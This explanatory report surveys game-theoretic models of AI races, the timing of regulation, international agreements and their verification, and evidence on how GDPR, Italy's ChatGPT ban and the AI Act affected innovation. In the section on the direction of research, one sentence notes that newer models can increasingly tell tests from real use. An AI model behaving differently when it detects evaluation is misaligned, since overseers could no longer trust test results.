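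In a short race, the final prize is much larger than what players earn along the way. If everyone is unsafe, the race finishes 1.5 times as fast, but a player keeps its winnings only with probability 1 − p, where p is the chance of a setback. Safety is better for the group when 1.5 × (1 − p) is below 1, which means p is above 0.33. But safe behaviour spreads by itself only when p is above 0.78, because unsafe players win more of the prize. An unsafe player gets the whole prize against a safe opponent and half against an unsafe one, while a safe player gets half against a safe opponent and nothing against an unsafe one. Averaged over both kinds of opponent, the expected prize is three times as large for an unsafe player, before allowing for speed and setbacks.

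Regulation helps when the chance of a setback is between 33% and 78%. Above 78%, players are careful without it. Below 33%, it makes the group worse off because the benefit of speed outweighs the risk. These limits depend on how much faster players move by skipping precautions. If skipping them tripled a player's speed, the limits would be 67% and 89%.

In a long race, the income from each round matters more than the distant prize, and players caught playing unsafely can lose that income. Unsafe play becomes rare if either the risk or the chance of detection is high enough. Han and colleagues found that players can then be too careful, in which case a government would do better to encourage some risk-taking.

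*A regulation dilemma in Artificial Intelligence development*, a later summary by the same group (Han, Santos and colleagues), reports that punishing every risk-taker in the simulation stifled useful innovation whenever the gain from speed was larger than the risk. To avoid this, a regulator has to know how long the race will last, how much time unsafe developers save and how likely a setback is. Regulators usually have none of these figures early in a technology's life, so they again face the Collingridge dilemma, here as a lack of data.

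They propose letting companies choose whether to sign a safety agreement, and punishing only those that sign and then break it. The American side of the Safe Harbor deal on personal data worked in much the same way. In the simulations, this approach produced good outcomes without over-regulation. However, the most reckless developers might not sign, and in a short race for a huge prize, one of them might be enough to cause the harm.

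Han and colleagues measure welfare by the players' average winnings. They find the same three zones when a setback also hits the other players. But harm to people outside the race would lower the 33% limit, so regulation probably does harm over a narrower range when a technology endangers bystanders.

### Learning by waiting and learning by using

Race models mostly treat the danger as known. In *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, Acemoglu and Lensman (2024) ask how fast a society should adopt a technology whose danger becomes clear only over time. In their model, the new technology raises growth in every sector that uses it, but it may turn out to have harmful uses. If it does, some sectors that adopted it can't switch back, and the damage grows with the technology's power.

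Each year without a disaster gives people more reason to think the technology is safe. In the paper's example, the technology starts with a 20% chance of being dangerous, and if it is dangerous, a disaster takes 20 years on average to arrive. After 20 years without a disaster, the chance that it is dangerous falls to about 8%, and after 40 years to about 3%. The best plan is to adopt the technology first in the sectors where it could do the least damage and speed up later. If the new technology grows by 2.6% a year and the old one by 2%, full adoption takes about 40 years.

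If the technology grows by 3.8%, full adoption should take almost 60 years. Faster growth is a reason to adopt more slowly here because a faster-growing technology does more damage if it proves harmful. And when the long-run benefits are very large, starting a few years later gives up only a small part of them. This result holds only if the damage in each sector would exceed the technology's output there. With smaller damage, faster growth is a reason to adopt sooner. The exact dates mean little because Acemoglu and Lensman had to guess several inputs.

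Unregulated companies adopt the technology too quickly because they bear only part of the damage. They may also adopt it too early in the most dangerous sectors. Disinformation, for example, may be disastrous for democracy and still make money for a social media platform. A uniform tax on use delays adoption in every sector, but it can't make the most dangerous sectors adopt last if they are also the most profitable. A government can do that by barring the technology from those sectors until it looks reasonably safe, and letting the others decide when to adopt it.

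The case for delay depends heavily on the assumption that society learns about the danger just by waiting. Joshua Gans (2024), in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, calls this "lab learning" and contrasts it with learning by doing, where harm shows up only once people use the technology. Suppose a period of use brings a benefit of 1 and, if the technology is harmful, damage of 4. A planner who sees a 30% chance of harm expects to lose 0.2 in the first period by adopting it. But full adoption also reveals whether the technology is harmful. If the planner can then withdraw a harmful technology, the next period offers a 70% chance of a benefit of 1, worth 0.7. This outweighs the expected loss of 0.2, so adopting early is the better choice.

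If adoption is irreversible, the advice depends on the planner's starting beliefs. Someone who expects AI to be beneficial should adopt more slowly than they would if they could learn nothing more, because they may soon receive bad news and be unable to undo the adoption. Someone who expects it to be harmful, and would otherwise never adopt it, may want to try it on a small scale to find out whether it is.

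Gans accepts that laboratories are good at screening drugs and building materials. They are worse at predicting how people will respond, such as how students will study once a machine can write their essays. Frontier AI seems to need both laboratory testing and learning by doing. Testing before deployment can show whether a model helps with a biological weapon, while everyday harms such as bad advice or lost jobs probably appear faster when a model is widely used. However, learning by doing does not help with an accident that society doesn't recover from.

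Economists have proposed several rules that combine the two kinds of learning:

- Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2026), in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, would have a regulator decide whether to release a system at once or test it in a restricted setting first, and then use the test results to release or withdraw it. They find that taxes can't do as well, because developers disagree about the risks and the regulator can't observe what each of them expects.
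- Koh (2026), in *Technology Speed Limits*, considers a regulator who doesn't know how developers learn. The best guarantee against the worst case is an adaptive cap on how fast the technology can grow, and no other rule gives that guarantee without tempting the regulator to abandon it later. This is about the clearest theoretical argument for pacing.
- Gans (2024), in *Regulating the Direction of Innovation*, finds that liability after the fact beats early bans in most scenarios, since companies then allow for possible harm when they choose a technology. Liability only works if somebody can pay for the damage, however, and no company could pay for a catastrophe.

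Uncertainty about safety research complicates any such rule. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) points out that each rule fixes one outcome and leaves another uncertain. A ceiling on risk, for example, limits the danger, but developers don't know how long they will have to wait if safety research goes badly.

### A worked example on timing

A simple example shows how much these assumptions matter. Suppose a rule costs a country 4 this year. There is a 10% chance that the technology is dangerous, in which case the country loses L by going a year without the rule. By next year the government will know whether the technology is dangerous and can act accordingly. Regulating now costs 4 for certain, while waiting loses 0.1 × L on average, so waiting is better if L is below 40.

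Now suppose that a late rule fails with probability 0.3, because companies and users already depend on the technology, and that the country then loses another 100. If the technology is dangerous, a country that waits loses L plus an average of 30. The break-even value of L, where 0.1 × (L + 30) equals 4, falls from 40 to 10.

The break-even point goes back up if we accept the objection about learning by doing. If the early rule keeps the technology out of use, the government learns nothing in the first year and has to keep the rule for a second year at a further cost of 4. Regulating early then costs 8, and the break-even point rises to 50. (Counting the cost of the late rule itself, which these sums leave out, would change only the last figure, from 50 to 46.) In terms of the Collingridge dilemma, the 30 represents the cost of losing control, and the extra 4 that of staying ignorant.

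The chance of danger matters at least as much as either of these, as the table shows.

| Assumptions | 5% chance of danger | 10% chance | 20% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| A late rule always works | Wait if L is below 80 | Wait if L is below 40 | Wait if L is below 20 |
| A late rule may fail | Wait if L is below 50 | Wait if L is below 10 | Never wait |
| A late rule may fail, and an early rule blocks learning | Wait if L is below 130 | Wait if L is below 50 | Wait if L is below 10 |

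Two officials who disagree only about whether the probability of danger is 5% or 20% can therefore reach opposite conclusions, and nobody can measure that probability for frontier AI. Climate policy poses a similar problem with better data. According to *Deep Learning for Solving and Estimating Dynamic Models in Economics and Finance* (2026), waiting can be best when people learn fast and the climate changes slowly, while slow learning and a risk of sudden tipping points favour early action. For realistic climate figures, the risk of irreversible damage usually outweighs the benefit of waiting to learn more.

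The example lets the government choose only between two dates for one rule, with no intermediate measures such as a duty to report incidents. It assumes that a year is long enough to learn the truth. It also treats a small chance of ruin as equivalent to a certain, moderate loss of the same average size, which many people would reject. Finally, it includes only one country. If half of L fell on foreigners and the government counted only losses at home, it would wait for any L below 80, instead of 40, in the simplest case.

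### Two countries and access to a market

Suppose two countries choose at the same time whether to regulate. If both do, each gets a payoff of 3. If only one does, it gets 0 because business moves to the other, which gets 4. If neither does, each gets 1.

Each country is better off without rules, whatever the other does. If the other regulates, a country gets 4 by staying unregulated and 3 by regulating. If the other doesn't, it gets 1 by staying unregulated and 0 by regulating. This is a prisoner's dilemma, because neither country regulates and both end up with 1 when they could have had 3. A promise to regulate doesn't help, because each country gains by breaking it.

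Placing conditions on market access can change the outcome. Suppose country A regulates first and penalizes unregulated products from country B. B now gets 3 if it follows and 4 minus the penalty if it refuses, so it does better by following if the penalty is above 1. A can anticipate this, so it expects 3 from moving first, compared with 1 if nobody regulates. A government with no rule of its own can't do this, because it has no standard for foreign products to meet. This is one way a market-led policy could slow cooperation.

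A ban deters B only if A's market is large enough. If B earns a fifth of its 4 there, a complete ban takes away only 0.8, less than the 1 it gains by staying unregulated. Complete bans in two such markets would together take away 1.6, which would be enough. The Montreal Protocol's trade measures relied on this effect.

Even with a penalty above 1, it is still stable for both countries to stay unregulated if neither dares to go first, because A is left with 0 if it regulates and B doesn't follow. B may doubt that A will keep its rule after the next election, or that A will really block products its own companies want to buy. B could also retaliate with its own penalty, or sell compliant models to A while developing riskier ones at home. The example leaves out these possibilities, as well as smaller countries that have no say in either rule but would share the consequences of an accident.

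The size of the payoffs is also open to dispute. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) challenges the belief that safety rules slow a country down so much that it must choose between protection and leadership. It cites OpenAI's warning that development would move to places with minimal oversight. If rules slow development only slightly, the unregulated country's payoff of 4 might be closer to 2, and regulating when a rival does would then be the best reply even without a penalty.

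### Which game is it?

A forum essay, *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, argues that people use the term "prisoner's dilemma" too freely. In a prisoner's dilemma, each side must prefer to race no matter what the other does. The worked example stops meeting that condition as soon as unregulated AI can hurt both countries. The table below keeps the original payoffs and changes one belief at a time.

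| What governments believe | Best reply if the other regulates | Best reply if it doesn't | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| The original payoffs are right | Don't regulate (4 against 3) | Don't regulate (1 against 0) | Nobody regulates, and both lose by it |
| One unregulated country is enough to cost both countries 2 | Regulate (3 against 2) | Don't regulate (−1 against −2) | Both regulate or neither does |
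| Each unregulated country costs both countries 2 | Regulate (3 against 2) | Regulate (−2 against −3) | Both regulate |
| Joint regulation is worth only 0.5 to each country | Don't regulate (4 against 0.5) | Don't regulate (1 against 0) | Nobody regulates, and both are better off |

Much of the dispute over early regulation is about which of these rows describes AI. A supporter of market-led policy may think that the rules themselves are the main cost, in which case there is no dilemma to solve and a foreign penalty is just a trade barrier. Someone who sees a prisoner's dilemma wants penalties and inspections. Someone who thinks a single uncontrolled system could ruin everyone mainly wants each side to be confident that the other will hold back. If each extra developer adds enough danger of its own, a country should regulate regardless of what its rivals do. These people may place the same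 value on safety and growth and still recommend opposite policies.

Katzke and Futerman (2025) argue in *The Manhattan Trap* that the race to superintelligence (AI far more capable than humans) is a trust dilemma, in which each side would hold back if it could be sure the other would too. Verification is enough to solve such a dilemma, because neither side wants to cheat a partner that complies. But inspections can also reveal military secrets, and according to research they cite, this is a primary reason arms control fails. Katzke and Futerman expect states to accept more exposure of their secrets than usual for a superintelligence treaty, because they have so much to gain from it.

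Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, model two states that each either pause or race towards superintelligence. They assume that racing carries a 15% risk of catastrophe, a figure loosely based on surveys of AI researchers. They then calculate the levels of harm from losing control of the system at which one type of game turns into another, measuring that harm against the value of winning safely, which they set at 1.

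The formulas give two thresholds for the harm from losing control when two evenly matched states are in a winner-takes-all contest and have little doubt that superintelligence is possible. If the harm is below about 1.6, both states race. Between 1.6 and 8.9, each will pause if it trusts the other to pause. Above 8.9, each pauses even if the other races. The thresholds fall to roughly 0.8 and 2.2 if states are less sure that anyone can build superintelligence. They also fall if the loser keeps some of the benefits. When one state is well ahead, it may pause while the other keeps racing in the hope of overtaking it.

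The mathematics supports only the conclusion that a pause can serve a state's own interest. Roussel and colleagues also suggest that the conditions for this may be closer than people assume, citing opinion polls, open letters and the safety institutes that governments founded from 2023. That evidence shows growing concern, but not that any government rates the harm of losing control above 1.6. Two of the seven authors work at the Future of Life Institute, which has called for a ban on superintelligence until it is safe. The paper's listed simplifications include that each state decides once and acts as a single person, whereas real leaders face elections and rivals at home.

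Research at the RAND Corporation, an American policy research organisation, doesn't settle on one game either. According to Roussel and colleagues, Abraham, Kavner and Moon's *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* accounts for what states earn during the race and what they believe about costs and timing. Root (2026), in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, adds risks that build up over time, such as misuse and the spread of dangerous systems, and finds that they could create conditions for cooperation.

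### Keeping an agreement

Even when two countries want an agreement, each has to consider what the other could gain by cheating. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025), a paper on building safeguards into AI hardware, judges a treaty's stability by that gain. Defecting first should increase a country's chance of winning the race as little as possible.

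Li Gan (2026) gives a numerical example of that test in *Agreements Have a Clock*. A leading country and a follower six months behind agree to stop improving their models. Each gets a payoff of 2.5 if both comply and 1 if both race. A country that cheats successfully gets 3.2 and leaves the other with 0.6. If inspectors discover the cheating in time for the other country to restart its programme, both get 1. Inspectors need about a 32% chance of catching cheating in time to make it unattractive.

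"In time" means before the follower overtakes the paused leader. A secret programme started at the beginning of the pause would take 12 months to do that. This is longer than the six-month lead because the follower makes most of its progress by absorbing the leader's ideas, and has fewer left to absorb as it catches up. But computing power keeps growing during the pause, so a secret programme started later would move faster. After a year of compliance, the follower would need only 8.6 months, and after two years only 5.7. Inspectors therefore have to check more intensively as the pause goes on, which costs more. In Gan's main example, after 18.9 months checking costs more than the agreement is worth.

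Halving the cost of monitoring extends the agreement to almost 32 months, while doubling the cost makes any agreement impossible. If both countries also commit to the same safety research, and inspectors can confirm it, the agreement lasts about 25 months. A government that might want a treaty later therefore has good reason to make verification cheaper now, whatever it thinks of regulation at home.

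Agreements between near equals are harder. If the follower is still six months behind but has as much computing power as the leader, it can catch up in 4.4 months, and an agreement can't begin at the original monitoring cost but can at half that cost. This case may be more relevant to the United States and China if their best models stay as close in quality as Stanford HAI found in 2026, although the United States may still have a large advantage in computing power.

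Gan acknowledges that much of this is guesswork. He has no evidence for how much countries value survival or strategic control, and he takes several other inputs from the judgments of the AI Futures Project, a group that writes scenarios about AI. One is a 75% chance of catastrophe if a single leading country develops at full speed. The results also depend heavily on whether the first country to finish can end the danger for everyone. If it can, a two-year joint pause cuts the risk of catastrophe to 7%. If the other country's programme continues regardless, the risk is 79%. The monitoring costs exclude the possible loss of secrets to inspectors. Even with affordable monitoring, both countries racing remains a stable outcome.

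In the same model, a country that regulates before its rival does can raise or lower the global risk of catastrophe, depending on the rule it chooses. A monthly ceiling on risk lowers the leader's own chance of causing a catastrophe from 75% to 65% if the foreign rival is ignored. But when the rival is racing, the ceiling raises the global chance from 80% to 97%, because the leader slows down late, when its models are most dangerous, and the rival catches up. A rule that spreads the delay more evenly and reserves a quarter of the leader's computing power for safety research lowers the global chance to 41%.

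## What regulation has cost innovation (studies from 2018 to 2026)

Researchers who model AI races have to assume how much a safety rule slows a country down, and the best policy often depends on that number. Since 2018, economists have measured how several rules affected innovation. Most of these rules concern privacy or employment, because binding duties on AI developers are too new for long-term studies.

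Researchers cannot observe what regulated companies would have invented without a rule, so they compare them with companies the rule doesn't cover. The usual method, difference-in-differences, subtracts the change among the uncovered companies from the change among the regulated ones. If the number of investment deals falls by 10% in Europe and rises by 5% in America, the estimated effect of the European rule is a fall of 15 percentage points. This estimate is reliable only if deals in both places would have changed at the same rate without the rule, and if the rule had no effect in America. Both conditions are doubtful in the studies of privacy law.

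### French companies with 49 employees

A French company that reaches 50 employees has to set up a works council with a budget of at least 0.3% of its payroll, create a health and safety committee and appoint a union representative. Aghion, Bergeaud and Van Reenen (2023), in *The Impact of Regulation on Innovation*, used this threshold to look for an effect of regulation on patents. Their data, from 1994 to 2007, covered 182,347 companies that started with 10 to 100 employees.

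Larger companies are more likely to hold a patent, but the share with a patent dips among companies with just under 50 employees. Since the dip could have other causes, the economists also looked at how exporters reacted when foreign demand for their products grew. Most patented more about two years later, but those with 45 to 49 employees didn't, apparently because growing would have taken them over the threshold.

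Aghion and colleagues then fitted a model of the whole economy to these patterns. In the model, the labour rules act like a tax of about 2.6% on profits, which cuts total innovation by 5.7% and annual growth from 1.7% to 1.6%. For exporting manufacturers alone, innovation falls by 15.2%. Unlike the dip in patents, these totals depend on the model's assumptions.

Almost all of the loss was in minor improvements. Among the most-cited tenth of patents, the dip below 50 employees is barely visible, perhaps because only a major invention is worth crossing the threshold for. By contrast, Griffith and Macartney, whom Aghion and colleagues cite, compared multinational companies across countries and found that strict job protection reduced radical innovation but not minor improvements. Other economists have found that job protection increases innovation, possibly because employees put more effort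 into new ideas when their employer can't easily threaten to dismiss them.

The 5.7% is not evidence of how much AI safety rules would reduce innovation, because a works council has little in common with a test for dangerous abilities. The threshold effect is more relevant. If a law applies above a certain amount of computing power, a developer may train its next model just below that amount, as French companies stopped at 49 employees.

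### Data protection and venture investment

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) replaced the 1995 directive on personal data. Lawmakers adopted it in April 2016, and regulators could enforce it from May 2018. It gives people rights to see, correct and erase data about them. A company that breaks it risks a fine of up to €20 million or 4% of its yearly revenue, whichever is larger.

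Jian Jia, Ginger Jin and Liad Wagman compared venture capital deals in the EU and the United States from January 2014 to April 2019. After enforcement of the GDPR began, the monthly number of EU deals fell by 26.1% relative to American ones, according to *GDPR Has Dampened Investment in European Tech Ventures, Study Finds* (2021), a summary by INFORMS, the society that published the research. The fall was about 31% for companies that relied heavily on data and 34% for early-stage deals. It was largest in the first six months of enforcement, and part of it lasted for the next six.

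A privacy law should hurt young, data-intensive companies most, and this is the best reason to think that GDPR caused the fall. The size of the effect is less certain, because comparing Europe with America overstates Europe's loss if the law led investors to move deals from one to the other. Suppose that each has 100 deals and 10 move from Europe to America. Europe has lost 10% of its deals, but it now has 18% fewer than America. Jia, Jin and Wagman got similar results when they compared the EU with the rest of the world, which makes this less of a concern, although some of the money could have moved there too.

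Jia, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *How Does Privacy Regulation Affect Transatlantic Venture Investment?*, found that US investors led 20.63% fewer EU deals each month after GDPR took effect, relative to deals in American ventures. EU investors led 12.98% fewer, but that estimate is too imprecise to rule out no change. Joint deals between American and European investors became about 37% more likely, mostly with a European in the lead, which offset part of the loss.

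Investors near a start-up can probably judge its legal position more easily than distant ones can. In 2018 that position was often unclear, because much of GDPR's meaning depended on court cases that hadn't happened yet. Many start-ups were also waiting for large platforms such as Google and Facebook to announce how they would comply, and some platforms did so only around the day the law took effect. Jia and colleagues treat this uncertainty as a cost in addition to the cost of compliance. If they are right, a regulator could reduce the damage by publishing clear guidance early, without weakening the rule.

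### The missing apps

Fewer deals don't necessarily mean fewer useful products, since investors might have dropped only the worst ideas. *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* (Janßen, Kesler and colleagues, 2022) tracked 4.1 million apps in Google's Play Store from 2016 to 2019. About 100,000 apps had been disappearing each quarter, but 600,000 disappeared when GDPR took effect. Over a third of the available apps left, and the rate of new apps fell by 47.2%.

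The missing apps included good ones. The number of new apps that reached 10,000 or 100,000 installations within a year fell nearly as much as the total number of new apps. Developers can't predict which apps will succeed, so a higher cost of launching stops some good ones too. Janßen and colleagues estimate that in the long run the drop in new apps reduces consumer surplus, the value users get from apps beyond what they pay, by 32%. That figure comes from a model of what users want and doesn't include the value of privacy.

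The main weakness of this research is the lack of a proper comparison group, because GDPR covers anyone, anywhere, who handles the data of people in the EU. In the year after it took effect, 42.1% of apps from EU developers disappeared, as did between 37.7% and 50% in each of six other countries, including India, Japan and Israel. Either developers worldwide reacted to GDPR or something else was removing apps everywhere. Google, for example, took down more than 700,000 apps in 2017 for breaking its policies.

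Janßen and colleagues reply that Google's clean-up came too early to explain the sudden jump in exits in 2018, and that new apps became just as scarce in Apple's store. Apps that asked for sensitive permissions, such as location access, were also nearly twice as likely to leave within a quarter (29.7% against 15.6%). In their survey of 650 German developers, one in seven had removed an app because of GDPR and one in eleven had decided not to launch one. The share who had removed an app is much smaller than the third of apps that left the store, although the survey missed developers who had already given up. GDPR probably caused much of the decline, but the evidence doesn't show that it caused all of the decline.

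Some of the law's other effects were temporary. Janßen and colleagues cite research that found websites shared data with fewer outside companies after May 2018, but only for a while. Their own data end in 2019, so the study can't show whether app developers eventually adapted too.

### Italy's ban on ChatGPT

Italy's data protection authority blocked ChatGPT for about four weeks from 1 April 2023, saying OpenAI had no legal basis for collecting personal data to train it. The authority let the service return after OpenAI responded to its concerns.

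Kreitmeir and Raschky (2023) made the first estimate of the harm from Italy's ChatGPT ban in *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology*. They reported that the output of Italian software developers fell by around 50% in the first two business days and then recovered. They counted only finished releases on GitHub, a website where programmers share code, as output. About 2.4% of developers released something on a given day, and the ban lowered this by 1.2 percentage points among those who listed an employer or other organisation. Their total activity on GitHub showed no clear change.

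The same two economists later replaced that paper with *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2024), which compared over 36,000 GitHub users in Italy, Austria, France and Spain during the four working days before Italy's ChatGPT ban and the four after it. Experienced developers produced about as much as before, apart from a small drop in routine work such as fixing bugs. Less experienced developers were about 10% more likely to produce something in the first two business days without ChatGPT. Before the ban, they may have been losing time to ChatGPT errors that they couldn't easily spot.

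*Beyond Code* (Bonabi, Bana and colleagues, 2025) came close to the opposite conclusion. It followed 88,022 users in Italy, France and Portugal for four months, including the weeks after the ban ended. Losing ChatGPT reduced developers' productivity by 6.4% and their use of new programming languages by 8.4%. Beginners gained the most productivity from having it. Four days is a short time in a software project, which is a good reason to prefer the longer period, but a longer period also leaves more time for other events in Italy to affect the results. The large number of users doesn't help with this, because only one country had a ban.

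*Capital Market Consequences of Generative AI* (Bertomeu, Lin and colleagues, 2023) found that during the ban, Italian companies more exposed to generative AI lost about 9% of their market value compared with less exposed ones, and that smaller companies suffered more. This loss seems too large for a four-week ban on one chatbot, so investors may have feared that longer bans would follow. *The impact of generative AI on information processing*, also by Bertomeu, Lin and colleagues, makes a cleaner comparison, between financial analysts who covered the same company from inside and outside Italy. The Italian analysts used less AI during the ban and issued fewer earnings forecasts.

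These figures may understate how much people rely on AI, because Italians could still reach ChatGPT through a virtual private network, which hides a user's location, and GitHub's coding assistant still worked. AI tools have also become far more capable since 2023, so a similar ban would probably do more harm now. But the Italian case is weak evidence about the harm from requiring tests before release, because a testing requirement delays a new model and leaves people with the previous one.

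### Early evidence on AI rules

Early research on the effects of the EU's AI Act has produced mixed results. After the European Commission proposed the law in April 2021, the creation of AI start-ups in the EU fell relative to the United States. But the American figures up to 2023 reflect the excitement that followed the release of ChatGPT, which would have widened the gap whatever law the EU had proposed. Regulatory approvals of AI medical devices showed no lasting change after the proposal.

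Investment data also don't show whether the EU AI Act has held back innovation. EU-based private equity and venture capital firms put $6.8 billion into local AI companies in 2025, up 83.3% from 2024, according to S&P Global (2026). The number of deals fell from 438 to 392, so the average deal roughly doubled, from about $8.5 million to $17 million. The smaller number of deals could mean that new companies were finding it harder to raise money. AI investment was growing in most places at the time, and Europe might have received more without the act.

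Companies have also launched some AI products later in Europe. Google opened its chatbot Bard to Americans in March 2023 but kept it out of the EU until July, after Ireland's data protection authority asked for more information about privacy. Apple announced a set of AI features in June 2024 and brought them to iPhones in the EU the following spring, attributing the delay to European competition law. European users waited months longer for these products, but neither delay came from a rule about AI safety. Companies also have an interest in blaming the regulator when a product isn't ready.

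The best-known figures for compliance costs are forecasts. When the Commission proposed the AI Act, it expected compliance work for a typical high-risk system worth €170,000 to cost about €6,000 to €7,000, and checks to cost another €3,000 to €7,500. The total is between 5% and 9% of the system's value. These estimates cover high-risk uses such as hiring and education, so they don't apply to the testing of frontier models.

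### Can a rule pay for itself?

In 1995, Michael Porter, a Harvard business professor, and Claas van der Linde argued that a well-designed environmental rule can lead to "innovation offsets" that make up for part of the cost of compliance or even exceed it, as *Mutually Assured Deregulation* summarises their case. They were challenging the assumption, held by many economists, that every binding rule costs a company something because the company would already have made any profitable change. A company that has to reduce its pollution may discover that it was wasting materials. The electronics makers that stopped cleaning with CFCs are a good example.

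The Porter hypothesis makes two claims that need different evidence: that environmental rules steer research towards cleaner products, and that they leave companies better off. Dechezleprêtre and Sato's 2017 review of the research on environmental rules, which *Mutually Assured Deregulation* cites, found that the effects on competitiveness were generally small and that rules could encourage innovation in cleaner technologies. This supports the first claim. It also undermines the idea that strict rules drive whole industries abroad, but it doesn't support the second claim, because companies still bear a small cost.

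An AI safety rule could similarly increase research into testing methods and safeguards, but it is less clear whether developers would profit. Cutting pollution often saves a company money by reducing waste, whereas a safeguard that stops a model from helping with a biological weapon benefits its developer financially only if customers, insurers or courts reward it.

*If Innovation in AI Systematically Violates Fundamental Rights* goes further than Porter and calls regulation the foundation of innovation. Its evidence includes aviation, where a North American passenger's chance of a fatal crash fell from 1 in 25,000 per departure in 1959 to about 1 in 29 million in recent years. An industry can evidently flourish under strict safety rules. But aircraft technology also improved greatly over those decades, and there is no unregulated airline industry to compare it with, the same problem Janßen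 and colleagues had with apps.

### Other reasons for Europe's lag

Anu Bradford, a law professor at Columbia University, argues in *The False Choice Between Digital Regulation and Innovation* (2024) that Europe's shortage of large technology companies, often cited as proof that regulation kills innovation, has other causes. European start-ups have less access to capital and face a market split by language and national law. Insolvency law in much of Europe also punishes failed founders for longer, which discourages people from starting companies. The United States has also been better at attracting talented people from abroad.

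According to Jia and colleagues, yearly venture investment averaged 0.2% of GDP in the EU over the past decade and 0.7% in the United States. Since 2013 the United States has had 137 venture funds larger than $1 billion, compared with 11 in the EU. The European Commission's *Funding the AI Economy* (2025) also recommends strengthening Europe's capital base.

The dates also support Bradford's account. Amazon, Google and Facebook were all large companies well before GDPR, so it can't be why they grew up in America. The EU's 1995 data protection directive was already in force, but it was much milder in practice. California adopted a broad privacy law in 2018 and still has most of the leading American AI developers, although companies in an established technology centre will probably tolerate rules that would deter newcomers elsewhere.

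Bradford's argument doesn't refute the GDPR studies, however. Capital markets and insolvency law can explain a gap that lasted for decades, but they can't explain why deals fell in May 2018, because they didn't suddenly change then. The GDPR and these older problems probably make each other worse. A start-up in a country with little venture capital depends more on American investors, who pulled back most from Europe. The same rule might therefore do less damage in the United States, where a start-up that loses one investor has many others to ask.

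### Rules and the direction of research

Regulation can also change what companies invent without changing how much they invent. *Balancing market innovation incentives and regulation in AI* (Bryan and Teodoridis, 2024) starts from the premise that markets alone steer innovation in the wrong direction. Companies do too little research that mainly helps others, and they may rush out a risky product to be first. Academic research can fill some of the gaps, but grants and reputation also influence what scientists study.

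Bryan and Teodoridis base their warning about regulators on the history of nuclear power. In the 1950s, researchers were working on dozens of reactor types that differed greatly in safety and efficiency. By 1962, the US Atomic Energy Commission was accepting applications only for "proven reactor concepts", and safety rules increasingly suited those designs. Light-water reactors, which use ordinary water for cooling, became dominant worldwide, though even then experts didn't consider them the most promising type. Bryan and Teodoridis think regulators locked in a worse technology by judging too early. However, the US Navy had already chosen light-water reactors for its submarines, which gave the design a large head start regardless of what regulators did.

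AI law is a more recent example of poor foresight. The Commission's first draft of the AI Act, published in 2021, ran to over 100 pages but didn't mention large language models, the technology behind ChatGPT. Early American state laws covered topics such as video job interviews. Rules like these impose costs without addressing the danger that people worry about a few years later.

Bryan and Teodoridis also see a risk in limiting model size, because more complex models may be easier to interpret and to align with what users want. This argument has weakened since 2024 because newer models can more often distinguish tests from real use, which makes some safety work harder.

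They conclude that governments should restrict developers in advance only where a harm is specific, foreseeable and preventable, and should otherwise rely mainly on liability. Even this rather market-friendly position leaves some room for early rules on frontier AI, because some dangers, such as help with biological weapons, are fairly specific and can be tested for.

### The cost of testing a frontier model

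The cost of testing a model is easier to estimate than the cost of a whole regulatory system. *The US Can Win Without Compromising AI Safety* (Wilson, 2024) puts the cost of a good set of tests before release at about $235,000. These tests could include attempts to misuse the model, automated tests of its abilities, and trials of how much it helps people with a dangerous task. Training Google's Gemini cost an estimated $191 million, so testing would add about 0.12%. It would add 0.3% for OpenAI's GPT-4, which cost about $78 million to train.

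Wilson worked for the Center for AI Policy, an advocacy group that wanted mandatory testing, and called the sum "back-of-the-napkin math". Models have also gained many abilities since 2024, so thorough testing today may cost far more. Training a leading model now costs hundreds of millions of dollars. The table shows how the share changes if testing costs 10 or 100 times Wilson's figure. It covers the two older models, an illustrative frontier model that cost $500 million to train, and a small one that cost $5 million.

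| Cost of testing | GPT-4 ($78 million) | Gemini ($191 million) | Frontier model ($500 million) | Small model ($5 million) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $235,000 | 0.3% | 0.12% | 0.05% | 4.7% |
| $2.35 million | 3% | 1.2% | 0.5% | 47% |
| $23.5 million | 30% | 12% | 4.7% | 470% |

Even at 100 times Wilson's figure, testing would add less than 5% to the cost of training the $500 million model. It would be a smaller share of the developer's total costs, because training costs leave out most salaries and the computing power needed to serve customers.

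Delay could cost a developer much more than the tests. If a new model would bring in an extra $1 billion a year, holding it back for four weeks would cost about $77 million in sales, over 300 times Wilson's testing bill. A developer can reduce this cost by testing during the last stages of training, and some customers will buy later. But if a rival releases a similar model in those four weeks, some customers may never come back. A rule that makes all frontier developers wait equally long would largely prevent this loss of customers to rivals, at least among companies in the same country.

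The estimated cost of testing also leaves out the expense of a failed test. If the model fails, the developer has to add safeguards, retrain it or give up the release, and any of these could cost far more than the test. The rule is meant to make developers do this, but they will still consider the expense when deciding whether to support it.

Wilson also argues that testing would be worthwhile because it would make people trust AI more, since in 2024 only 5% of American businesses used AI and 39% of Americans would trust it at work. Testing might have that effect in cautious industries such as medicine. But businesses quickly adopted AI for ordinary office work and programming the following year without a federal testing law, so the lack of official tests can't have held them back much.

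### Small companies and frontier developers

Fixed costs are hardest on small companies. Wilson's $235,000 would use up almost 12% of the funds of a start-up that had raised $2 million. The maximum GDPR fine is also fixed, at €20 million, for any company with yearly revenue below €500 million, so a firm with €5 million in revenue could in theory owe four years' revenue. Regulators have to keep fines proportionate, but the maximum may still frighten investors.

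Governments can ease this burden through regulatory sandboxes, which the AI Act provides for. In a sandbox, a company tests a system under official supervision before selling it. According to *If Innovation in AI Systematically Violates Fundamental Rights*, participants get advice on what the law requires and avoid fines if they follow the agreed plan. This addresses the uncertainty that seems to have put investors off after GDPR. But nobody has yet shown that sandboxes lead to more AI products, and a start-up still needs time and staff to take part.

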